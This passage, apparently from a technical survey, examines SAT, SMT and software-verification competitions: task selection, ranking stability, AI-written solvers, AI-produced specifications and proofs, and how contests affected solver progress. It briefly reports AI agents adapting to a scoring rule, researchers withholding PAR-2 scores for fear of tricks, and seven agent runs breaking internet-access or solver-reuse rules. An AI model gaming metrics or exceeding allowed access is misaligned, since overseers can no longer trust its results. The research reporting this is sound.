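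The Pseudo-Boolean Competition similarly caps each submitter at 5% of the selected problems. No one reached the cap in 2026, because the organisers received only three sets of new problems, all for the optimisation track. The decision track therefore used only older problems, which developers could download from the archives beforehand.

The organisers also limited easy problems to 20%, because solvers had answered many of the 2025 problems very quickly. They counted a problem as easy if every solver in a small representative group could solve it within 60 seconds. By this definition, 35.5% of the available decision problems were easy. The limit makes it easier to tell solvers apart but makes the selection less typical of the submitted problems.

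The organisers pick problems at random from each group of similar ones, which stops a large group from dominating. They remove duplicates by comparing the files' fingerprints, so the same problem can appear twice if its variables are renamed. SMT-COMP also selects at random, after removing problems that every solver answered in under a second in earlier years. Its random seed depends partly on a New York stock index, so its organisers cannot steer the selection.

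SV-COMP relies least on new tasks. During a training phase, the organisers run each team's tool on the tasks in the public repository and publish the results. Developers fix bugs, submit new versions and report faulty tasks. The organisers freeze the task set about two weeks before this phase ends. In 2026 the training phase involved 7.5 million verification runs, about seven times as many as the final evaluation.

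This procedure catches many mistakes in both tools and tasks, but entrants have practised on the tasks that decide the ranking. The freeze prevents last-minute changes to the tasks but doesn't prevent overfitting. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, by contrast, keeps some of its tests hidden.

### How stable are the rankings?

Even without tuning, the choice of tasks can decide who wins. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, re-examined the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition, in which 29 solvers ran on 500 formulas. Removing a single formula changed the ranking in 164 of the 500 cases, and in 36 of those it changed the order of the top three.

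Fawcett and colleagues then drew 10,000 new sets of 500 formulas at random from the originals. Each set left out some formulas and counted others more than once. The official winner came first in only 38% of these sets, and 16 different solvers came first at least once. After a statistical test, they put 17 solvers in a tie for first place. The 500 formulas were too few to separate the others from the winner, even if the 17 were not equally good.

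Using more tasks can help. In a track with 5,000 formulas, one solver was a clear winner, and only 30 of the formulas could change the ranking if removed. An organiser could use the same removal test to decide when to split prize money.

Resampling cannot detect overfitting, however. A solver tuned to every family in the original set will also do well on random selections from it. To find out whether its advantage is real, someone has to test it on tasks from outside that set.

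### Do the gains of AI-written solvers last?

AI can automate the whole tuning process. Yu and colleagues built SATLUTION, a system of AI agents that plan and make changes to a SAT solver. The system began with five solvers from 2024 and went through 70 rounds of changes. In each round, it tested the new version for correctness and then ran it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition.

The researchers then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used during development. Three of these solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. On the same machines, the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The improvements therefore carried over to the next year's competition. But more than half of the 2025 formulas were old submissions, and the researchers give no separate results for the 184 new ones.

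The agents also adapted to the scoring rule. At first their feedback depended mainly on the number of formulas solved, and they improved most on unsatisfiable ones. The researchers withheld PAR-2 scores until after round 33 because they feared that the agents would find tricks to improve them. When the researchers added these scores, the agents turned to solving satisfiable formulas faster.

According to Green and colleagues, a language model also wrote some of the code in AE-Kissat-MAB, the official 2025 winner. AE-Kissat-MAB beat the runner-up, Kissat-public, by 173 to 163 on satisfiable formulas but lost by 154 to 158 on unsatisfiable ones, so someone who mainly wanted proofs of unsatisfiability might have preferred Kissat-public.

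Green and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of overfitting. For each family, the agent saw 80% of the formulas, and the researchers held back the rest. They compared the best specialist with the strongest of four recent competition winners for that family. On the unseen formulas, the specialist scored better in 121 of the 189 families. Its PAR-2 score was on average 12 times better, or five times better when the time for checking proofs was included.

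The agents showed little sign of having memorised the formulas. The typical specialist scored almost the same on seen and unseen formulas (a median ratio of 1.01). But the unseen formulas came from the same families as the seen ones, and often from the same generator.

The researchers then tried specialist solvers in five real systems. For each system, an agent wrote a solver using formulas from one set of jobs, and the researchers ran it on new jobs. The table shows each solver's performance relative to existing tools, including the time spent checking answers. Values above 1 mean the specialist did better.

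| System | Unseen formulas, against competition winners | New jobs, against the system's usual tool | New jobs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan (circuits) | 10.4 | 2.2 | 8 of 16 |
| ORFS (circuits) | 40.4 | 1.2 | 32 of 32 |
| CBMC (C programs) | 1.9 | 0.11 | 13 of 15 |
| Kani (Rust programs) | 6.5 | 0.59 | 3 of 7 |
| Conda (software packages) | 4.8 | 0.04 | 2 of 4 |

The advantage shrank in all five systems and disappeared in three. The comparison leaves out jobs that the specialist could not finish, so the last column matters too. Overfitting is only part of the explanation. The usual tools do not spend time on proofs, and some reuse work between related questions, which the specialists cannot do. Conda's default tool uses a faster, specialised method instead of an ordinary SAT solver. Against Conda's older tool, the specialist scored 0.89 on the only new job that allowed a comparison.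 Still, a buyer who expected a faster Rust verifier based on the results for unseen formulas would have received a slower one.

Results in scheduling are similarly uneven. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) describes an AI-written solver for factories with transport robots. The solver beat the best published schedules for seven of ten problems in one set but for none in another.

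AI entrants also make it harder to keep tasks unseen. In early trials, Green and colleagues let their agents search the web, but could not reliably keep the agents from coming across the test formulas, which are in a public database. They turned web search off for the main experiment. They then audited all 567 runs, found that seven had broken the rules on internet access or on including existing solvers, and repeated those seven. A model may also have seen public formulas during its training. To be sure that a task is new to an AI entrant, organisers would have to write it after the model's training ended or keep it private until the contest.

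## Why does VerifyThis need human judges, and could AI change that?

New tasks protect a contest against overfitting, but someone has to state each one precisely. VerifyThis leaves that step to the contestants, so people have to judge whether each team proved the right thing. This judgement matters more now that AI systems have become very good at writing proofs.

### One day of proving, one day of judging

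VerifyThis usually has three 90-minute challenges, and contestants may use any programming language and verification tool. The 2026 event in Turin was open to teams of up to two people (Ayoun, 2026, *VerifyThis 2026*). The organisers reserved the second day for discussing and evaluating the solutions.

Li-yao Xia and Jacques-Henri Jourdan won the main prize, ahead of Marco Eilers and Jonáš Fiala. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre won the prize for one-person teams, and two teams won student prizes. VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* also lists a prize for the most impressive use of AI, which went to Nicolas Klose, who competed as NaginAI. The announcement gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the result was.

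Besides ranking teams, the organisers want to bring researchers together and find out how usable the tools are. Ayoun particularly encouraged several teams to enter with the same tool, and people to enter with tools that others had developed. If only a tool's developers use it, a good result may reflect their skill rather than the tool's quality.

### What the judges read

In one problem from the first contest, in 2011, teams had to verify a short program that finds the position of a largest element in a non-empty array:

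```c
int x = 0, y = length - 1;
while (x != y) {
  if (a[x] <= a[y]) x++;
  else y--;
}
return x;
```

The program compares the elements at the two ends and discards the smaller one. For the array 5, 3, 7, it discards 5 and then 3, and returns position 2, counting from 0. A solution could contain these conditions:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Precondition: what the program may assume | The array has at least one element |
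| Postcondition: what the program must deliver | The result is a valid position, and no element is larger than the one there |
| Loop invariant: a step in the proof | No discarded element is larger than both a[x] and a[y] |

The verifier checks that the invariant still holds after each round of the loop. When the loop ends, x and y are equal, so no discarded element is larger than a[x], as the postcondition requires.

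If the verifier accepts the proof, the judges don't need to check its steps, but they do need to read the first two conditions. If a team wrote "exactly one element" in the precondition, the verifier would still accept the proof, but the proof would cover only arrays in which there is nothing to search. If the team required only that the program return a valid position, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy that condition.

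### An empty list is always in order

Sorting shows how hard it can be to write a complete specification. Suppose that a team specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The obvious repairs don't work either:

| Specification of the output | What a program may return for 3, 1, 2 |
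|---|---|
| In ascending order | An empty list |
| In ascending order, with the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| As above, and every value occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In ascending order, and a permutation of the input | Only 1, 2, 3 |

A permutation of the input contains each value exactly as often as the input does. A verifier would accept useless programs for the first three specifications, so a script that only runs the verifier can't distinguish those specifications from the fourth.

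Even the fourth may be too weak, depending on what the user wants. It permits a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one, which for 20 different elements can mean 2.4 × 10^18 attempts. If the elements are customer records sorted by name, it also permits the program to swap two customers who have the same name. A specification can also be too strict. If it requires every element to be larger than the one before it, no program can sort the list 2, 2.

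### Assumptions and unfinished work

Judges also have to look for hidden assumptions. A script can search for added axioms, but a convenient choice of number type is harder to detect. Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, translate Rust programs into Lean for a benchmark of AI-written proofs. They replace floating-point numbers with exact ones, and often fixed-size integers with unlimited ones. They acknowledge that the proofs are therefore about idealised computations. With unlimited integers, the faulty function from the introduction, which strips a minus sign, would count as correct.

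With 90 minutes per challenge, some teams will not finish. Suppose one team proves only that its program's output is in order. Another writes the full specification for sorting and proves everything except one step about permutations. A pass-or-fail script gives the point to the first team, although the second has probably done more. Judges can give credit for the harder attempt, but they have to decide how much the missing step matters.

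### AI on the contest's own problems

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) turns the contest's problems from 2011 to 2024 into 154 tasks for AI models. A model must write the specification, program and proof for one of seven tools. It gets one attempt without examples, then four more with the tool's error messages. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 3.62% on the first attempt and 9.37% by the fifth. All nine models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

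The results also show why judges struggle to compare entries that use different tools. After feedback, o3-mini passed 25.3% of the tasks with CBMC, a verifier for C, and 21.4% with Verus, a verifier for Rust. It passed 9.7% with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and none with VeriFast. The tasks were the same, but success can mean different things with different tools. CBMC can report success after checking a fixed number of loop iterations, whereas a Dafny proof covers any number.

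A task counted as passed if the tool reported no errors, so a model could pass with a weak specification. Deng and colleagues asked each model to assess whether its own solutions matched the tasks. The true success rate may therefore be lower than 3.62%.

### AI with a supplied specification

Most benchmarks avoid this problem by giving the AI a specification that it may not change. For *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and had language models write programs and proofs for most of them. They report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates probably count a task as solved if any of several models solved it, since Li and Wang put the best single model at 17.9% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues also report 96% on DafnyBench, an older benchmark, and that figure is a combined score of this kind. *Automating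 Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts the best single model on DafnyBench at about 89%.

The three languages also had different sets of tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using equivalent specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three. The choice of tool still made a large difference. With 15 rounds of repairs, Google's Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

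Nine months later, an AI system solved all 77 problems in Lean. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, without any special training. They set no time limit and restarted failed runs from the saved work. The typical problem took 49 minutes, and the average cost would have been about nine cents at DeepSeek's list prices. The comparison with Gemini's 7.8% isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues also used an AI judge to reject unsuitable programs. Without that filter, Gemini scored 9.1%.

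Late-2026 models do well on larger projects too. VeriSoftBench contains 500 theorems from 23 software repositories, on subjects such as compilers and type systems. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, using ordinary coding tools, proved all 100 theorems in a subset. The total fell to 89 when Lwin excluded proofs that relied on non-standard axioms, some of which came from the repositories' own unfinished proofs. Lwin did not test the model on the other 400 theorems.

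Li and Wang's benchmark is harder for current models. It contains 159 Rust programs with specifications, and the AI has to supply the proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0% overall and 50.0% of the harder tier, where programs average 289 lines. GPT-6 Sol solved 18.9%. Each agent was limited to 100 tool calls per program. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 10.7% under that limit, but Ganguly and colleagues allowed the same model up to 10,000 turns on other benchmarks and got near-perfect results. The tasks differ, but a higher limit would probably raise the scores.

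### When AI also writes the specification

A benchmark comes closer to VerifyThis if the AI has to work from prose. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,006 programming contest problems and tests writing specifications, programs and proofs separately. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct Rust program for 97.51% of them and a correct specification for 57.16%. When given the program and specification, it produced an accepted proof for 13.82%. When it had to do all three together, it succeeded on only 6.76%.

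An agent can do more than a single attempt shows. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success with proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repairs to 48.5% after ten. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of simpler problems.

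Programs with several functions are harder because their specifications must also fit together. If one function relies on another to return a positive number, the second function's postcondition must guarantee it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Success Does Not Compose* with DafnyCOMP, a set of 400 programs with two to five functions each. The best model succeeded on only 2% of programs whose functions form a chain, even with eight tries.

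These models are older than the ones Lwin tested, so DafnyCOMP doesn't show that composition is still hard for AI. With GPT-6 Astra, Lwin completed a connected 28,600-line proof about a logical system, though a person gave strategic guidance and the theorems were supplied.

| Benchmark | What the AI receives | What it writes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | Specification | Program and proof | 7.8% in February 2026, 100% in November |
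| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Existing code and theorems | Proof | 65% with Gemini-3-Pro, 100% with Claude Opus 5 |
| AutoSpec | Program and specification | Proof | 3.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, 73.0% with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| VerifyThisBench | Prose | Specification, program and proof | 3.62% with o3-mini in 2025 |
| VeriContest | Prose | Specification, program and proof | 6.76% with GPT-5.5 in 2026 |
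| DafnyCOMP | Program with several functions | Specifications that fit together | At most 2% on chains with eight tries |

A high score for verified programs can be almost meaningless if nobody examines the specifications. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which an AI model writes Dafny programs from prose. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked basic properties, such as whether the program ends, without checking whether the program solved the problem. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the 94.7% figure does not measure the model's ability to write one.

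### Comparing with a reference specification

The most exact substitute for a judge is a reference specification, which the organisers write in advance. An entrant must then prove that their own specification allows exactly the same behaviour. CLEVER works this way, but its method accepted only 81.3% of Claude's specifications on the part of the benchmark without known errors. Sosso and colleagues think nearly all of Claude's specifications were valid. If so, the method rejects many valid specifications.

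There are two likely reasons. An equivalence proof can be hard to find even if one exists, and a problem described in prose often leaves a choice open. For the largest-element problem, one team might exclude empty arrays in the precondition, while another returns −1 for them. Both are reasonable, but the specifications are not equivalent.

The reference may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues mention that the AI company Harmonic found errors in 10% of the specifications in VERINA, another Lean benchmark. For some of its own harder problems, Zhao's group proved that every clause matters. For example, without the clause requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, a sorting program could return any ordered list. This check can find redundant clauses but not missing ones.

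### Trying wrong answers

A less laborious method is to test whether a specification rejects wrong answers. The organisers start with a correct program and introduce small faults, such as replacing a plus with a minus or an "and" with an "or", as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes. They run the faulty programs and collect outputs that differ from the correct ones. A good specification should reject all these outputs and accept the correct ones.

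This method can catch mistakes that human experts miss. Xie and colleagues had experts review all of VeriContest's specifications, but the tests still exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. In one problem, a program has to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition also accepted −9 and −8, because it didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative.

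The tests depend on which wrong answers the organisers try. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that requires only a non-negative result. Tests that try only negative wrong answers would miss the fault, because the postcondition rejects them all. A test would reveal it only by trying a wrong answer that the postcondition accepts, such as 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

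A score based on these tests is also hard to interpret. For a function that swaps upper and lower case, *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports that an empty specification scored 0.09 on one such measure, an inadequate AI-written one 0.36 and an exact postcondition 0.94. The scores rank the three correctly, but an organiser would have trouble choosing a pass mark, and a contestant would not learn from the score what to fix.

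Problems with several correct answers cause more trouble. In the array 7, 3, 7, positions 0 and 2 both hold a largest element. If the reference program returns 2 and a faulty one returns 0, the test may count 0 as wrong and penalise a correct specification for accepting it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 61 extra problems whose outputs needed a problem-specific judge, and that these had no test suites. Some postconditions also can't be run as programs, for example if they concern infinitely many values. Xie and colleagues could convert 85% of their postconditions into programs and had people review the rest.

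### Running the finished program

Organisers can also run the verified program on ordinary examples. Vempaty and colleagues did this with their own system, which required every part of a program to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (about 11%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (about 15%) on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the tests or in translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain some failures.

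A program can also pass the tests despite a poor specification. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the tests, only 535 (41%) also had specifications that passed VeriContest's checks. In the other cases, the AI seems to have written a working program but proved too little about it, or proved it only under the wrong conditions, though some of the specifications may have failed because a proof of equivalence was hard to find.

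### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read the prose and the specification together, as a human judge does. When Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini-3 Flash in Dafny, the verifier accepted 43 solutions, but an AI judge rejected 12 of them. Among all the models' solutions, the researchers found some programs that contained contradictory assumptions and others that used a simpler algorithm than the problem required. A specification of inputs and outputs can't prevent the second failure.

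Lwin's system starts a fresh AI reviewer that can't see how the first agent reached its proof. The reviewer looks for weakened statements, redefined terms, and conditions that nothing can satisfy. On 672 mathematics problems, it accepted 662 proofs on the first reading. A review cost $1.20 on average, and finding a proof cost $3.52. But the benchmark supplied the statements, so the reviewer never had to check whether a statement was a correct translation of a vague description.

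AI reviewers make mistakes on that harder task, as they did in the project on statistical theory. Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to check whether translation had changed the meaning of their specifications. People who then read a random sample still found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In a contest, entrants might also learn what a particular reviewer tends to overlook.

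Another option is to have two AI agents write specifications independently and compare them. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies this idea to the rules for who may join a clinical trial, which it breaks into separate numerical conditions. A disagreement can point a human judge to an ambiguous phrase. Agreement is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a vote among solvers is in SMT-COMP.

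None of these methods measures elegance, one of VerifyThis's criteria, but a contest about safety could drop it. Judges could then read only the specifications and leave the proofs to a kernel or verifier. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median proof has 94. At ten minutes each, a judge could read 240 such specifications in 40 hours, ten times the number of teams in Turin. Tests with wrong answers could first remove the weakest entries, and AI reviewers could mark suspicious clauses. People would still have to decide what the original description meant, ideally before the contest starts.

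## Did annual competitions cause the progress of SAT and SMT solvers?

SAT solvers now handle formulas that were far too hard for those of the early 1990s. The most important advance, clause learning, came before the annual competitions began in 2002, so the competitions cannot have caused it. They probably sped up later progress by giving developers shared tasks, open code to build on and a regular test of new ideas. The evidence that they did the same for SMT solvers is weaker.

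### Old solvers on new computers

Faster computers alone would make solvers seem to improve over the years. To separate this effect from improvements in the solvers themselves, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas.

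| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Both teams solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one of a team's three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware, but they declare no clear winner. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), a review article, cites the experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

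Nobody can divide the credit exactly between better solvers and newer computers, because each adds to the benefit of the other. The old solvers solved an average of 53 formulas on the old computer. Newer solvers alone added 41 and a newer computer alone added 27, but together they added 138. Developers also design solvers for the computers of their day. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 contest, did best of all the solvers on the new computer but worst of the three new solvers on the old one.

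The formulas came from earlier contests, and developers had often tuned their solvers on them, which may have favoured the newer solvers. The researchers also did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct.

### Thirty years of winners on one machine

For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected past winners, repaired their code where necessary and ran them all on the same hardware for up to 5,000 seconds per formula. The table gives some of their counts for two of the six benchmark sets.

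| Solver | 300 formulas from 2011 | 400 formulas from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 19 | 14 |
| GRASP (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 205 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 249 | 281 |

The newest solvers also lead on the 2011 formulas, although Laurent Simon, who helped start the annual series, had suggested that newer contests might select tasks that favour newer solvers. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. The figures for individual old solvers are less reliable. GRASP narrowly beat zChaff on the new computer in the Time Leap Challenge but did far worse than Chaff here, perhaps because the two teams used different versions of GRASP.

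Biere and colleagues wanted to refute a claim by Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva that there had been no major breakthrough in SAT solving for almost two decades. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition as entrants or organisers. Sakallah and Marques-Silva have a stake too, since they wrote the solver GRASP. Both sides may be right, because many small improvements can add up to a large gain without a breakthrough.

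Results from different years are a poor measure of progress because the tasks change every year. The winner of the sequential track solved 327 formulas in 2025, and satsuma-iter+kissat won it in 2026 with 276, but this does not mean that solvers got worse. Winners of different tracks are also hard to compare. According to SAtRes, Mallob won the 2026 Parallel track with 300 solved formulas and solved 301 in the Cloud track, where it was the only qualified entrant.

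| 2026 track | Solved by the top solver | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Maximum core-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (sequential) | 276 | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 |
| Parallel | 300 | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 |
| Cloud | 301 | 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 |

A new winner may not be better than the previous one. The 2023 winner solved 285 of that year's formulas, while the 2022 winner solved 232 of them, but on the 2022 formulas the older solver led by 281 to 272. In *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) ask whether the formulas that entrants submitted biased the 2023 result.

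### Where clause learning came from

In the early 1990s, a typical solver guessed the value of a variable, applied unit propagation and guessed again. At a dead end, it reversed its latest guess. Suppose that a formula contains these two clauses:

1. not a or not c or d
2. not a or not c or not d

The solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for ten other variables, and then guesses that c is true. Clause 1 forces d to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The ten guesses in between did not contribute to this dead end, but if the solver has to try all 1,024 combinations of their values, it can reach the same dead end 1,024 times.

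A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to a and c and adds the clause "not a or not c", so it never sets both to true again. It can then jump straight back to the guess about a, where the new clause forces c to be false.

Fichte and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. It included solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written examples of several methods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's basic guessing solver solved 4 of the 200 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98. On the 1999 computer, the basic solver solved 6 and the clause-learning solver 31, so faster hardware did little for the older method's results. When another program simplified the formulas first, the gap on the 2019 computer narrowed, with the basic solver solving 45 and the clause-learning solver 104.

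GRASP introduced the modern form of clause learning in 1996. Chaff made it much faster in 2001, partly by doing less work during unit propagation. A clause matters for propagation only when all but one of its alternatives are false, so Chaff watches just two alternatives in each clause. In a clause with 100 alternatives, the other 98 can become false without the solver having to look at the clause.

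GRASP and Chaff both came out of research on chip design. Marques-Silva's 1995 thesis was about switching circuits, and both solvers were presented at conferences on electronic design. Engineers wanted to check whether a circuit could go wrong within a fixed number of steps, and these checks produced formulas with tens of thousands of variables. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports that clause-learning solvers handled these formulas up to 100 times faster than any other approach.

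The only SAT contests before 2002 took place in 1992, 1993 and 1996, and Chaff appeared five years after the last of them. Chip designers' needs explain the work on both solvers better than the contests do, though they may have helped, because the 1993 contest introduced the DIMACS format.

### How a contest can speed up progress

The case that competitions caused progress is stronger for the years after 2002. A shared format lets anyone run any solver on any formula. Public tasks with known answers expose bugs, and regular comparisons show which ideas work. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* counts 19 solvers in the 2002 contest. Only four used clause learning, and many crashed. Entrants were more robust the following year, which the article attributes to the available benchmarks and published results.

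Open code then let developers build on each other's work. The siege solver came third in 2003 outside the official ranking, but its source code now seems to be lost. MiniSat appeared the same year with short, readable code that anyone could extend. Its descendants include Glucose and the MapleSAT family. MapleSAT solvers won every year from 2016 to 2019, each time with a new technique added by a different set of authors. Of 5,355 formulas from earlier contests, the four winners solved 3,570, 3,636, 3,640 and 3,703.

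The same thing has happened with Kissat. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that a new version won all three categories of the main track, beating solvers that other teams had derived from older versions.

Winning also brings recognition, which matters to students and young researchers, although its effect on their work is hard to measure. Researchers can earn recognition in other ways too. GRASP and Chaff, for example, earned their developers a major award from the computer-aided verification community in 2009.

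The dates of later advances suggest that contests are better at testing and spreading ideas than at producing them.

| Advance | First appearance | Success in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating variables before the search | SatElite, 2005 | Won in 2005 by a wide margin |
| Simplifying the formula during the search | PrecoSAT, 2009 | Won in 2009 |
| Better prediction of which learned clauses to keep | Paper on Glucose, 2009 | Won in 2011 and 2012 |
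| Separate search modes for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas | Paper by Chanseok Oh, 2015 | Won in 2016 |
| Adding variables to shorten the formula | Paper, 2012 | A new version won in 2023 |

PrecoSAT is the best example of a contest entry that came before the related paper. Biere and colleagues describe it as the first solver to simplify formulas in this way during the search, and a paper setting out general rules for this followed in 2012. By contrast, the idea that won in 2023 had been in print for 11 years before someone found a better way to break ties when applying it.

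### SMT solvers

SMT-COMP similarly has a standard input format and a large library of tasks, both called SMT-LIB. But Winterer and colleagues support their argument that contests stimulate progress by citing the SAT Competition and CASC, a contest for theorem provers, rather than measurements from SMT-COMP.

SMT-COMP's effect is also harder to isolate, because SMT solvers also benefit when the SAT solvers inside them improve. In 2026, for example, a combination of the SMT solver Bitwuzla and Mallob won the parallel contest for bit-vector problems by a wide margin. The benefit is not automatic, though. Biere and colleagues mention a test of 2019 SAT solvers on bit-vector problems. The solvers generally beat MiniSat, but the SAT contest's runner-up finished only seventh.

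### Can anything separate the causes?

Hardware kept getting faster after 2002, and demand from industry and research grants continued, so progress during the annual series doesn't show that the contests were responsible. Commercial solvers for integer programming, which finds the best whole-number solution to a set of inequalities, also improved greatly. They had paying customers but no annual contest like the SAT Competition, which suggests that such a contest isn't necessary for rapid progress. But integer programming has long had a public library of test problems and published speed comparisons, features that may have helped make the SAT contests useful.

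A comparison within SAT solving is more revealing. Many programs use a solver incrementally, giving it a series of related problems and keeping what it has learned from earlier ones. A scheduling program might look for a timetable with at most ten clashes, then nine, then eight. In *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva say that this is by far the most common practical use. They built a solver that let them switch recent contest-winning techniques on and off.

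This solver solved 978 of 1,550 contest formulas with all the techniques on, while MiniSat from 2008 solved 603. MiniSat did better inside an optimisation tool that uses SAT solvers incrementally. The tool solved 779 problems with MiniSat and 741 with the solver that had the new techniques. When the newer techniques were switched off in that solver, the tool solved 792.

Kochemazov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers assess solvers, but it is also some of the best evidence that contests influence solvers. If industrial demand had guided developers directly, solvers should have improved at their most common use too. Instead, they improved mainly on the kind of task that the main contest scores. The evidence is limited because Kochemazov and colleagues did not adapt the new techniques to incremental use. Biere and colleagues also cite later work in which CaDiCaL far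 outperformed MiniSat on one incremental task. *SAT Race 2015* introduced a track for incremental solving, but it attracted fewer entrants than the main track.

The SAT Competition's proof requirement is a clearer case of a contest changing what developers build.

### Hooker's objection

Contests can also reward the wrong kind of work. Hooker (1995), an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Testing Heuristics* that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why. It also requires polished code, which takes time that researchers could spend on more experiments. Hooker thought the field had confused research with development and wanted controlled experiments like those in other empirical sciences.

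The history of SAT solving partly supports this. In 2014, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi pointed out that theory still could not explain why SAT solvers worked so well in practice. Biere and colleagues showed when performance jumped but left the reasons to later work, and Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer.

Open code partly overcomes the objection, because a researcher can change one part of MiniSat without polishing a whole solver, and comparing the two versions comes close to a controlled experiment. Winterer and colleagues publish results even for derived solvers that improve too little to win, because developers can learn from the effect of each addition. Kochemazov and colleagues' switches come even closer to what Hooker wanted, and their experiment relied on code and formulas from the contests. Such experiments can show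 which change helped, but explaining why takes further work.

### Caused, sped up or recorded?

The competitions have recorded progress, but the record is reliable only when someone reruns old and new solvers on the same tasks. Boehm1 solved 19 of the 2011 formulas, and Chaff, which predates the annual competitions, solved 103. By 2022, the number solved had risen to 249. Most of the measured gain therefore came during the competition years, but it built on clause learning, which the competitions did not produce.

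It is reasonable to believe that the competitions sped up this later progress, because developers repeatedly extended earlier winners and their gains were largest on the tasks that counted towards competition scores. The size of the effect is unknown, and many of those who credit the competitions, such as Järvisalo and colleagues, have helped to run them. There is little support for the stronger claim that the competitions caused the progress, since computers would have kept getting faster and demand from chip design would have continued without them. The evidence also does not show how much of the benefit would have come from a common format, public tasks and open code without ranking the solvers.

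## Who runs these contests, and can their results be reproduced?

Comparing old and new solvers fairly takes people, computers and old software that still runs. Most organisers are researchers, many of whom also develop competing tools, and they depend on computers that universities or Amazon provide. SV-COMP now publishes enough material for outsiders to repeat its runs, but small differences in timing could still change a close ranking.

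### The people

Each of the first 13 editions of SV-COMP had a single organiser, Tomáš Vojnar in 2018 and Dirk Beyer in the other years. A committee took over for the 2025 edition because the event had become too complex for one person. Beyer and Strejček list 19 people for 2026, two of whom hold two roles each.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Chairing the competition | 2 |
| Quality of the verification tasks | 4 |
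| Category structure | 1 |
| Software that runs the tools and computes the scores | 6 |
| Reproducibility | 1 |
| Checking that tools qualify for entry | 7 |

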